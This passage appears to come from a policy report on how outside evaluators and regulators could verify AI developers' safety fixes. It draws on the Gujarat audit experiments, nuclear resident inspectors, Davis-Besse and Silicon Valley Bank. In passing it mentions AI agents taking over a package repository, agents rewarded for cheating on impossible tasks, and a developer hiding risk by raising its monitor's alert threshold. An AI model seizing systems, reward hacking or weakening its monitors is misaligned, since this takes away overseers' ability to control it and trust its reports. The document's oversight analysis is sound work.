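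The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, whatever they found.
3. A second team revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate, judged by those repeat measurements, earned more.

The researchers also had measurements repeated at plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust from chimneys), but the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, where someone would put an invented number.

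Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully in the new one, which suggests that the incentives changed the reports and that the experiment did not simply attract more honest auditors.

In a final survey of both groups, plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations. The average effect was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

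Few studies of auditing combine random assignment with a direct measurement of the truth, so this one deserves a lot of weight. Its main limitation is that the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so how much each contributed is unknown. Assigning auditors at random or paying them from a pool might have achieved much less on its own.

### What could carry over to AI

Pooled payment and a fixed fee would carry over most easily, since they don't depend on what the auditor measures. Random assignment could work if several organisations are competent to check the fix. Even a random draw among three organisations would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one.

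The repeat measurements are harder to copy for AI. A second team in Gujarat could put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Some AI fixes are nearly as simple to recheck. For example, a second team could test whether a sandbox can reach the internet or whether staff pause work within 30 minutes of an alert. Retraining is much harder to recheck because two honest teams could write different scenarios and reach different conclusions about the same model. The second team can also only repeat the first team's work if the developer has kept the same checkpoint.

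This weakens the deterrent. Suppose an auditor has wrongly passed five fixes, and a second team rechecks a random 20% of all fixes. If a recheck always exposes a bad fix, the chance of catching the auditor at least once is 67% (1 − 0.8^5). If it exposes a bad fix only half the time, the chance drops to 41%. An auditor who is caught could also plausibly claim that the second team used harder tests.

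Extra pay for accuracy depends most heavily on pollution being easy to measure, because it requires a right answer to compare the auditors' results with. If the second team's tests are no better than the first's, paying auditors to agree with the second team would encourage both teams to run the most obvious tests.

Gujarat also had a regulator that read the reports and could shut a plant down. AI evaluators mostly report to the developer and the public, so more truthful reports might change developers' behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

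### The Independent Foreclosure Review

Governments have often ordered companies to hire their own reviewers, with mixed results at best. In April 2011, US banking regulators issued orders against 14 mortgage servicers, and later against two more. Mortgage servicers collect loan payments and carry out foreclosures, and employees had been signing foreclosure documents without checking them, among other failings. Each servicer had to hire an independent consultant to review its 2009 and 2010 foreclosures and identify borrowers it owed compensation. The servicers selected and paid the consultants, and regulators approved the choices.

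The servicers paid the consultants nearly $2 billion. In January 2013, with most of the work unfinished, the regulators began to replace the reviews with a settlement, which eventually covered 15 of the 16 servicers. Those servicers agreed to pay about $3.9 billion in cash to some 4.4 million borrowers and to provide roughly $6 billion in other help, such as easier loan terms. The servicers had spent about half as much on consultants as borrowers received in cash. Regulators sorted the borrowers into broad categories and paid them between a few hundred dollars and $125,000, in most cases without establishing whether the servicer had harmed them.

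The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the review in 2013 and blamed its problems on the complexity of the work, overly broad guidance from the regulators, and their limited monitoring of whether consultants were consistent. Consultants used different methods, so two borrowers with the same complaint could have got different answers depending on who serviced their loans. The GAO reported in 2014 that the regulators had negotiated the payments with limited information about errors because the reviews were incomplete.

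The GAO's findings show that approving each auditor was a poor substitute for specifying the work to be done. They do not show that the consultants went easy on the servicers, although people often cite this episode as an example of captured auditors. Members of Congress questioned the consultants' independence, and the arrangement gave them reason to. But the consultants' bills grew with the work, so they had little financial reason to keep it small.

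An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake. If it ordered several developers to hire a reviewer for "loss of control incidents" and left each reviewer to define the term, it would get several expensive reports that nobody could compare. Common criteria for closing an incident, a pilot on a few dozen incidents, and a fixed fee for each stage of the work would help.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

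The privacy assessments of Facebook were cheaper and ran as planned, but they missed the most important failure of the period. In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. Its order required the company to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval.

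PwC examined whether the controls in Facebook's programme were working. Facebook had designed the programme and written the description of it that PwC used. For February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that the company was protecting users' information.

In December 2015, in the middle of that period, The Guardian reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. A personality quiz app had collected information about quiz takers and their friends. Facebook later estimated that this could have affected up to 87 million people. As a corrective action, Facebook told those who held the data to delete it and accepted their assurances that they had. In 2018, The New York Times reported that copies still existed.

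PwC's conclusion may have been defensible because it was about a particular set of controls, but the public could not have known how little that covered. An assessor with a broader task might have read a newspaper report about a serious privacy failure, asked what Facebook had done about it, and requested proof of the deletion.

The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and rewrote the rules for the assessments. Assessors now have to gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves, and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's management tells them. The FTC can also remove an assessor, but Facebook still pays for the assessments. The FTC evidently thought weak evidence was a bigger problem than who pays, which seems right for these assessments. An auditor from a central pool who had only tested Facebook's own list of controls would probably have missed the same thing.

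Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI carries a similar risk, because the company and the evaluator agreed its scope together.

### Anthropic, Accenture and the open letter

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm that sells Anthropic's products, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and its staff will red-team models, assess their alignment and test safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

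Accenture was already a major commercial partner of Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (Constellation Research, 2025) describes a December 2025 agreement under which Accenture was to train 30,000 consultants to promote Claude. The two companies also planned to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture for designing new products based on Claude.

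On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on embedded evaluation. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* sets out its minimum conditions for independence:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- No payment or reward should depend on the findings.

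Nothing public suggests that Accenture fails the conditions on ownership or contingent payment, but it seems very unlikely to meet the condition on other business. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict, and Anthropic did not answer NPR's request for comment.

Anthropic said that it would fund the work directly because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. No settled system for such funding exists yet. Anthropic chose Accenture partly because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice. The deal is non-exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic will add other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

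Urgency is a decent reason for Anthropic to pay, but a weaker reason for it to pay a firm that also promotes Claude, although few independent organisations could supply so many people so quickly. Accenture has some protection against pressure. Even if it received Anthropic's entire $1 billion, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. It also has a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI, and its clients would be angry if it had hidden a fault that later hurt them. But Enron was a similarly small part of Andersen's revenue, and Faculty's managers may depend on Anthropic much more than Accenture does.

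Four weeks later, Anthropic set out its own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could meet these criteria but fail the open letter's condition on other business, so the two standards differ in the case that prompted the argument.

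If Accenture checked one of Anthropic's fixes and reported that it had failed, the finding would be credible because reporting it would go against Accenture's commercial interest. A finding of success would need more support, and Accenture could provide some of it by publishing its full test results and letting another evaluator repeat a sample of the tests.

### METR's donations and free access

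METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on donations and accepting no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It does accept free access to models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR planned to fund its work at Anthropic with its own money.

Free access is still worth a great deal, as the $400,000 of credits for the Hugging Face investigation showed. Refusing payment removes one tie to the developer but barely reduces the developer's control over whether that access is renewed. A company could not cut METR's fee after an unwelcome report, but it could stop sharing the unreleased models that METR needs for much of its work. NPR reports that METR has acknowledged this, writing that free use and its work with nonpublic models "incentivize a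 cordial relationship with AI companies".

Donations can also have ties to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the funding of the AI Evaluator Forum, the association of twelve organisations that released the open letter. It describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that pay for evaluators. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

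Bak-Coleman is a firm critic who regards warnings of human extinction from AI as crank claims, and his charts of connections do not show that any donor influenced a finding. But he is fair to hold METR to its own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Many people probably would trust an oil company's auditor less if the auditor's donors owned shares in oil companies.

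METR has published unfavourable findings about both of its main subjects, including the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and the weak argument in Anthropic's risk report. This is good evidence that it can criticise the companies it depends on, but it does not show whether METR would have been harsher if it didn't depend on them. The Gujarat researchers answered that kind of question by sending a second team, and so far nobody has done the same with an AI evaluator.

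### A small field with many connections

A stricter rule about personal ties would be hard to meet because the field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, said anyone with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

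Movement between the two sides is common. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives several examples:

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and contributed to the safety documentation for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
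- One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of how quickly the company was improving its models, which METR published shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

The employment question in AEF-1, the evaluators' common standard, covers only whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time. Someone who had a job offer could truthfully answer "No", and METR's checklist recorded "No" in the case at Anthropic. Scientific journals generally consider a longer period. PNAS, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

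An evaluator's prospect of a job at an AI developer is more worrying than past employment there. Someone hoping to join Anthropic next month has a good deal to gain from pleasing it, while someone who has left OpenAI and sold any shares has little to gain from pleasing OpenAI and may know exactly where to look for a half-finished fix. A sensible rule would have evaluators disclose past work and stop assessing a company as soon as they begin to talk to it about a job. A team of six might lose one member for a few months under this rule. Barring everyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years would be much more disruptive, and would remove many of the people best able to find a fault.

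Organisations can have the same conflicts as individuals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests that it values its independence, or at least expects to be worth more. But an evaluator's owners could become very rich if a developer likes their work, and a ban on payments that depend on findings would be hard to apply to a purchase offer made a year later. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding, but Bak-Coleman notes that it does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator.

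### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random or regulator assignment | The developer cannot pick a lenient auditor | The auditor may lack the right skills or need weeks to learn the systems |
| Pooled fees | No single developer controls the auditor's income | Someone must set the contributions and run the pool |
| Rotation | One client's goodwill is worth less | Each new team starts with less knowledge, and more people learn the company's secrets |
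| Ban on other business | The auditor's firm has no sales to protect | Most large consultancies could become ineligible |
| Second checks | A false pass becomes risky | Part of the work happens twice, and a second team needs access |
| Liability for false assurance | A false pass becomes expensive | Small evaluators may be unable to get insurance, and reports may become vaguer |

Assigning auditors, instead of letting developers choose them, helps most when auditors differ in strictness and the developer knows it. With so few evaluators, a fully random draw could send an interpretability company to test a computer network. It would be better to draw from a list of organisations with the right skills and no serious conflict of interest. The developer would have to admit whichever organisation was drawn, even one that had criticised it, and developers will not like that. A regulator could choose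 the auditor instead, if it had the staff to judge competence.

**Pooled fees** have support even from Anthropic. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have an independent nonprofit run a fund that selects and pays assessors, possibly supplemented by philanthropic donations. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest would pay for up to 200. Finding people to do the audits would be much harder than funding them. A voluntary pool would leave auditors dependent on the developers as a group, since any company could stop contributing after a bad report. A compulsory levy would avoid this but require legislation. The United States has funded its regulator of company auditors through mandatory fees since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal.

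**Rotating auditors** too often can weaken audits. Italy has required listed companies to change auditors regularly for decades. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran et al., 2015) found that audit quality there was lower in the first three years after a change than later. Frontier AI changes so fast that three years of weaker auditing would cover several generations of models. Changing auditors in the middle of a check also works badly. METR and Redwood, for instance, should finish checking OpenAI's monitoring patches before a different team checks the next fix.

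**A ban on other business** is the simplest rule to write. Sarbanes–Oxley prohibits accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would disqualify Accenture from evaluating Anthropic and OpenAI. That would be a real loss of capacity, but a firm can choose which business it wants. Free model credits need different treatment because an evaluator has to use the model to test it. The developer could supply the credits needed for the evaluation, and a pool or the evaluator could pay for any other use.

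Among the remedies, the strongest case is for starting with **second checks**, because they also show whether the others are necessary. Rechecking one fix in five would add about 20% to the cost if each recheck repeated the whole job, and less if the second team focused on the most important results. The second team should know the closure criteria but not the first team's conclusion, and should add some held-out tests of its own.

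**Liability** would discourage careless assurance, but it can also drive auditors out of the market. A US court convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm collapsed, leaving four global accounting firms instead of five. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. An AI evaluator with a few dozen staff could not pay even a small part of the damages from a serious incident, so it would either stop offering assurance or hedge all its conclusions. A fix can also fail later through no fault of the auditor. Liability should therefore apply to false statements about the work itself, such as claiming 3,000 trials after running 300, and not to every honest conclusion that turns out to be wrong.

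Nobody has tested these remedies on AI evaluators, and there are too few developers to randomise by company, as the Gujarat experiment did. A trial could randomise individual fixes instead. Four or five developers might submit 100 fixes in total over two years. An independent fund would choose the evaluator for a random half, developers would choose for the rest, and second teams would recheck all of them. At $1 million a check, the trial would cost at least $200 million, the same as one year of Anthropic's planned spending on evaluation. Rechecking only the fixes that passed would cost less. If evaluators chosen by developers wrongly passed 30% of bad fixes and those chosen by the fund passed 10%, the trial could miss the difference, because many of the 100 fixes would presumably be good, leaving fewer bad ones to compare. An effect as large as the one in Gujarat would be much easier to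 detect.

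## Regulator staff on site

A company can choose its auditor and decide whether to rehire it, but it can't do either with government inspectors. In nuclear power and banking, the United States assigns inspectors to one plant or bank for years at a time, so they learn how it works and can notice when something changes. Working this closely with a firm also creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Both industries have also had serious failures while government staff were monitoring them.

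### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in 1978. Every plant has at least two, and the NRC employs about 150 in all. The inspectors visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns from employees. They also read the plant's corrective action documents to check that it has identified its problems and fixed them. Some inspections take place at night or at weekends.

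Federal regulations entitle resident inspectors to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", according to the text on FindLaw. The plant must give them an office, and its employees may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. A plant that shut out its inspectors would break the law, whereas an AI developer that turned away its embedded evaluators would not.

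The NRC tries to keep its resident inspectors objective. It requires them to disclose existing relationships with plant staff and to leave a site after seven years, and it discourages them from attending social events with plant employees.

### How the NRC checks a fix

The NRC grades problems by colour, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. A white problem leads to an extra inspection of the plant's response. The procedure for this, NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), took effect in July. Suppose a worker hung a warning tag on the wrong valve, and an emergency cooling system was out of action for a month. The inspectors would take roughly these steps:

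1. Establish who found the closed valve, how long it had been closed, and what earlier chances the plant had missed.
2. Check that the plant used a systematic method to find the root cause. "The worker broke the tagging rule" would not do, because the procedure lists calling a broken requirement a cause among the common mistakes.
3. Check the extent of condition, which here means looking for other valves in the wrong position.
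4. Check the extent of cause, meaning where else the root cause could produce a fault, even a different one. If the fire sprinklers use the same confusing tags, they belong in the review.
5. Confirm that each root cause has a corrective action that would stop the problem from recurring, or a good explanation of why it has none.
6. Inspect the actions that the plant has finished, and get a date for each of the others so that inspectors can return.
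7. Check that the plant has decided how it will measure whether the actions worked.

Reviewing the extent of cause would be a valuable addition to AI investigations. After OpenAI's agents took over the package repository, an extent-of-condition review would have looked for other shared services with similar flaws. An extent-of-cause review would also have covered secure servers, because it would have looked for other agents that had been given impossible tasks and had been rewarded for cheating in the past.

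Inspectors must do more than confirm that the plant has done an analysis, but they do not have to repeat it. If a plant has more serious problems, inspectors independently assess how far the problems and their causes extend, under NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021). In the worst cases, they first decide whether the plant should keep running.

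This is a good procedure, but it depends on the people applying it. After the Columbia plant in Washington State made an illegal shipment of radioactive waste, inspectors accepted the plant's review of the extent of condition. An NRC employee formally objected, and a panel of colleagues investigated. NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) states that the panel "could not understand" why the inspectors had found the review appropriate, because the inspectors' own report described inadequate procedures, inaccurate surveys and poor management of filters.

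### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio then run by FirstEnergy, were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a hole about the size of a football. Leaking cooling water, which contains boric acid, had corroded through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressure, and it wasn't designed to do that. The NRC later estimated that the lining could have burst within another 2 to 13 months of operation.

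The leak had gone on for years and left plenty of signs. During refuelling in 2000, plant staff photographed rust-coloured deposits that had flowed from the lid. Filters on the air monitors around the reactor clogged so quickly that staff were changing them every couple of days instead of every month. The GAO reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors had information about the deposits and the clogged filters but were not alarmed.

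There were several reasons for this:

- The inspectors knew little about how badly boric acid could corrode the lid, and treated the deposits largely as a housekeeping problem.
- The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a well-run plant, so it received only the standard amount of inspection, while regional managers concentrated on plants with known troubles.
- FirstEnergy gave the NRC false information. In 2006 it accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency about earlier inspections of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million.

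More senior officials also missed a chance. After other plants found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then let it keep running until 16 February 2002.

The inspectors already had the clues, so more time on site would not have helped much. Someone who knew about corrosion might have recognised them on a short visit. Similarly, a government inspector sitting beside OpenAI's responders in June 2026 might easily have agreed to let the hacking test continue.

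### Verifying the repairs before restart

The NRC handled the repairs much better than the warning signs. In April 2002 it set up an oversight panel with members from its headquarters, its regional office and its resident staff at the plant. The plant could not restart without the agency's approval. The panel wrote a restart checklist that covered the root causes, the physical repairs, the plant's safety programmes, the performance of its managers and operators, and the plant's readiness to run again.

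FirstEnergy replaced the lid with one from an unfinished plant in Michigan. If the panel had verified only that repair, it might have closed the case within months. But the checklist also required a search for problems elsewhere, which found faults unrelated to the corrosion. Debris could have clogged the strainer that supplies the emergency pumps with water after a major leak, and damaged some of the pumps. The plant might have needed this equipment if the lining had burst.

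In autumn 2003, FirstEnergy brought the cooling system up to normal operating pressure for a week, without starting the reactor, and looked for leaks. That December, an NRC team watching the operators found continuing weaknesses, so more work followed before the agency allowed a restart in March 2004. The agency also ordered outside assessments every year for five years, covering operations, engineering, corrective action and safety culture. The shutdown cost the company roughly $600 million.

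The replacement lid's nozzles were made of the same crack-prone alloy. Inspections in 2010 found new cracks in them, this time before serious corrosion had set in, and in 2011 the company installed another lid with nozzles made of a more resistant alloy. The 2002 repair had removed the damage but left one of its causes in place, and later periodic inspections caught cracks that the restart checks could not have shown.

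The panel could use specialists, write its criteria in advance and keep the plant shut until FirstEnergy met them. Each month of delay cost the company a lot of money, so it had a strong reason to produce the evidence. An AI regulator would have similar leverage if it could keep a training run or a set of tests switched off until the developer showed that the fix worked.

### Fewer inspection hours from 2026

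In March 2026 the NRC decided to reduce its routine inspections. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed the changes, which together with related measures would cut inspection hours by 38%, from about 2,012 per site each year to roughly 1,250. Each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, who will take over some work from visiting specialists.

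Specialist teams will still inspect how plants identify and correct problems, but only every three years. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the commission's decision, which also takes two people off each team and narrows the scope of its inspection. Inspectors will spend less time on boric acid corrosion too.

King has good evidence that the industry has become safer. Serious precursor events, incidents that could have led to an accident, fell by about 60% over 25 years, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the early 2000s. But Davis-Besse also looked like a good performer. Specialists are most likely to spot what a generalist overlooks, so replacing some of them with residents seems a poor way to save hours. An NRC employee quoted by CNN said that inspectors have made "significant safety findings" that the plants had missed.

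### Bank examiners and their findings

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises banks alongside other agencies. Its regional Reserve Banks assign a dedicated team of examiners to each of the larger banking groups. In 2014, the teams for the eight largest groups had 15 to 20 people each. Teams read internal reports, meet managers regularly and examine particular topics in more depth.

Suppose examiners find that a bank's plan for a sudden loss of deposits relies on a credit line it has never tested. They can issue a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must deal with over a reasonable period, or a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank sends a remediation plan, carries it out and submits evidence. If the bank doesn't resolve the finding, the Federal Reserve can take stronger action, such as a formal enforcement order.

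*The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up* (2026), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), explains that who closes a finding depends on how it arose. If examiners made the finding while looking at one bank, the dedicated team and its managers at the Reserve Bank decide. If it came from a horizontal review, which examines the same topic at several banks, a separate oversight group makes the final decision. This brings in people who do not deal with the bank every day, but it can be slow. For five of the six horizontal findings the OIG looked at, examiners took several months to close the finding after the bank submitted its evidence. Examiners often waited until the next annual review.

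Delay is frustrating for a bank that has done the work, but it is more dangerous when the fix has failed, because nobody knows about the failure yet. The inspector general selected only 15 findings, and not at random, so they can't show how common delays were.

### The open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It grew quickly and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They took out $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

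Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review that came out seven weeks later. It counted 31 open supervisory findings at the time of the failure, about three times as many as at similar banks. Examiners had identified several of the weaknesses that mattered:

- In November 2021 they issued six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back.
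- In May 2022 they issued three more, on the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit.
- In November 2022 they told the bank to expect a finding on how it managed interest rate risk.

Despite the liquidity findings, examiners kept rating the bank's liquidity as satisfactory. They started work on an enforcement agreement in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed. Meanwhile, the bank responded to breaches of its own interest rate limits by changing its model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay. This lowered the reported risk without changing the bonds the bank held. An AI developer could similarly lower its reported risk by raising the suspicion threshold for its monitor's alerts.

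Complicated fixes take time, so an open finding does not prove that a bank is ignoring it. But the review concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was, and did too little to make it quickly fix the problems they did recognize. It attributed this to a slow, consensus-driven process in which staff felt they had to keep gathering evidence before acting.

Davis-Besse's inspectors failed to recognise a problem, while the bank's examiners recognised several but did not get them corrected. More on-site staff would have done little about either failure. An AI supervisor would need specialists who can recognise warning signs, and deadlines that automatically trigger restrictions if missed, such as a pause in a developer's training run. The equivalent for the bank would be a limit on its growth.

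### Relying on the bank's own auditors

Since October 2025, the Federal Reserve has left much of the checking of fixes to the banks. A large bank's internal audit department examines the work of other departments and reports to the board. Aiken and Williams (2025), in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told examiners to stop doing their own "duplicative" checks of a fix unless they had rated the bank's internal audit unsatisfactory.

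*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) softened this a little. Under the revised memo, examiners should assess the internal auditors' work on each fix and rely on it if it is satisfactory. They can still do their own checks if internal audit is ineffective, does not exist or has not checked the fix. But they may not keep a finding open to see whether the correction lasts. They should close it promptly, then issue a new finding or take more forceful action if the problem returns.

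Barr, who was still a governor of the Federal Reserve, strongly opposed the policy. In the speech *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, Barr (2025) argued that it would let banks decide whether they had fixed their own problems. He gave the example of the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed mortgage companies. In 2018 the regulator's inspector general criticised it for sometimes accepting the word of the companies' internal auditors without independent checks. Barr also warned that a planned 30% cut in the Federal Reserve Board's supervision staff would make it harder to respond quickly.

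There is a reasonable case for using internal auditors, because they know the bank well and examiners who repeat competent work have less time for banks where nobody has done any. But examiners may not know when the auditors' work stops being competent. The inspector general found that examiners assess a bank's internal audit roughly once every three years, and thinks they should consider doing so more often now that they depend on it. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners issued their finding on internal audit only ten months before the bank failed.

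Closing a case before monitoring whether the fix lasts is sensible when a repeat would do little harm and be easy to spot. It is a bad rule for the most serious AI failures, because the evidence that a fix did not last might be another break-in. A developer's internal safety team could act as internal audit for minor fixes, but an outsider should check the serious ones and keep those cases open through at least one major model update.

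Under the Federal Reserve's new approach, examiners must describe each deficiency clearly enough for a typical bank employee to understand what is wrong and what the corrected state would look like. This part of the approach is worth copying because it comes close to requiring closure criteria from the start.

Both regulators have also become more lenient about problems that companies find themselves. A bank that reports a weakness and promptly starts a reasonable fix will usually receive a nonbinding observation instead of a formal finding. When a plant identifies a white problem itself, the NRC now follows up through routine sampling instead of the special inspection described above. This leniency rewards honesty, which matters a great deal when outsiders cannot see most failures. But it also means that regulators check the fix less, and a company that is good at finding faults may still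 be bad at correcting them. A regulator could reduce the penalty for a failure that a developer reports and still verify the fix as thoroughly as any other.

### Do inspectors look in the right places?

Inspectors cannot check everything, so someone has to decide where they go. Letting inspectors choose uses their knowledge, but it also lets them avoid a company they like. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, with the same researchers and regulator as the audit experiment there.

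The regulator's inspectors normally chose most of the factories they visited. Researchers randomly selected half of 960 plants and roughly doubled their inspections over two years, assigning the extra visits at random. Inspectors found more violations, but compliance improved only slightly. The regulator mostly punished extreme polluters, and the random visits found fewer of these than the visits inspectors chose themselves.

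The experiment doubled inspections and removed inspectors' choice of plants at the same time, so it could not separate the two effects on its own. The researchers therefore used a statistical model of how the regulator chose plants and how plants responded. They estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The regulator's inspectors visited half the plants less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest could receive ten visits.

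This is good evidence that inspectors' judgement can be valuable even in a system with many weaknesses. The threefold figure depends on the model, so it is less certain than the experimental result. It also comes from a setting where inspectors had a decent idea of which plants were dirty. Discretion works badly when inspectors' initial impression is wrong, as it was at Davis-Besse, where they thought they were at a good plant.

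For AI fixes, it makes sense to combine supervisors' own choices with random selection. Supervisors with 50 fixes to review and time for 20 could choose 15 themselves and draw five at random from the remaining 35. They should find more failures through their own choices than through random selection. The random draw would show how many failures they are missing, and no developer could count on a friendly supervisor to skip a particular fix.

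### How capture happens

Career incentives are the most familiar route to capture. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank, at a much higher salary, may not want a reputation for being difficult. US law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the regulator before working for a bank they supervised. The evidence on how much the prospect of a bank job affects supervision is mixed. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more US bank regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was intense, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that leniency earns them jobs. Banks may value people who know strict rules well, although that could give regulators a reason to make the rules complicated.

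Daily contact can have a similar effect even when the examiner has no prospect of a job at the bank. An examiner who spends three years with a bank's risk managers will probably come to like some of them. The managers know more than the examiner about most things and supply nearly all the documents. Objecting to their explanations every week is tiring, and an examiner who is wrong about a technical point looks foolish.

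In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. He interviewed about two dozen of its staff. They described a culture in which people feared contradicting their bosses, sought consensus until findings lost their force, and deferred to the banks. One employee told him that within three weeks on the job, "I saw the capture set in". Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire outspoken people and encourage them to disagree.

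Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of its examiners at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and the New York Fed dismissed her seven months later. She said her superiors had pressed her to change her finding that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and fired her when she refused. She sued in 2013. A judge dismissed the case in 2014 on legal grounds, without ruling on whether the New York Fed had been too soft on Goldman.

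Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in September 2014. In one, a senior supervisor described a Goldman transaction with a Spanish bank as "legal but shady". Supervisors questioned Goldman about it, but the recordings suggest they were anxious not to seem too aggressive.

The New York Fed rejected her allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed her because of her performance, not her findings. Its president, William Dudley, told a Senate committee that a supervisor was more like a fire warden, who makes sure a building will not catch fire, than a police officer on the beat. Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts of interest.

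The recordings cover a few months at one bank and do not establish who was right about Segarra's dismissal, but they support part of what two dozen staff had told Beim in interviews two years before Segarra arrived. The interviews and recordings are limited evidence, though both come from inside the institution. The behavior they describe did not require bribery or a job offer. A team that wants to stay on good terms with a developer could behave in much the same way, whether it works for the government or for METR.

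### What rotation costs

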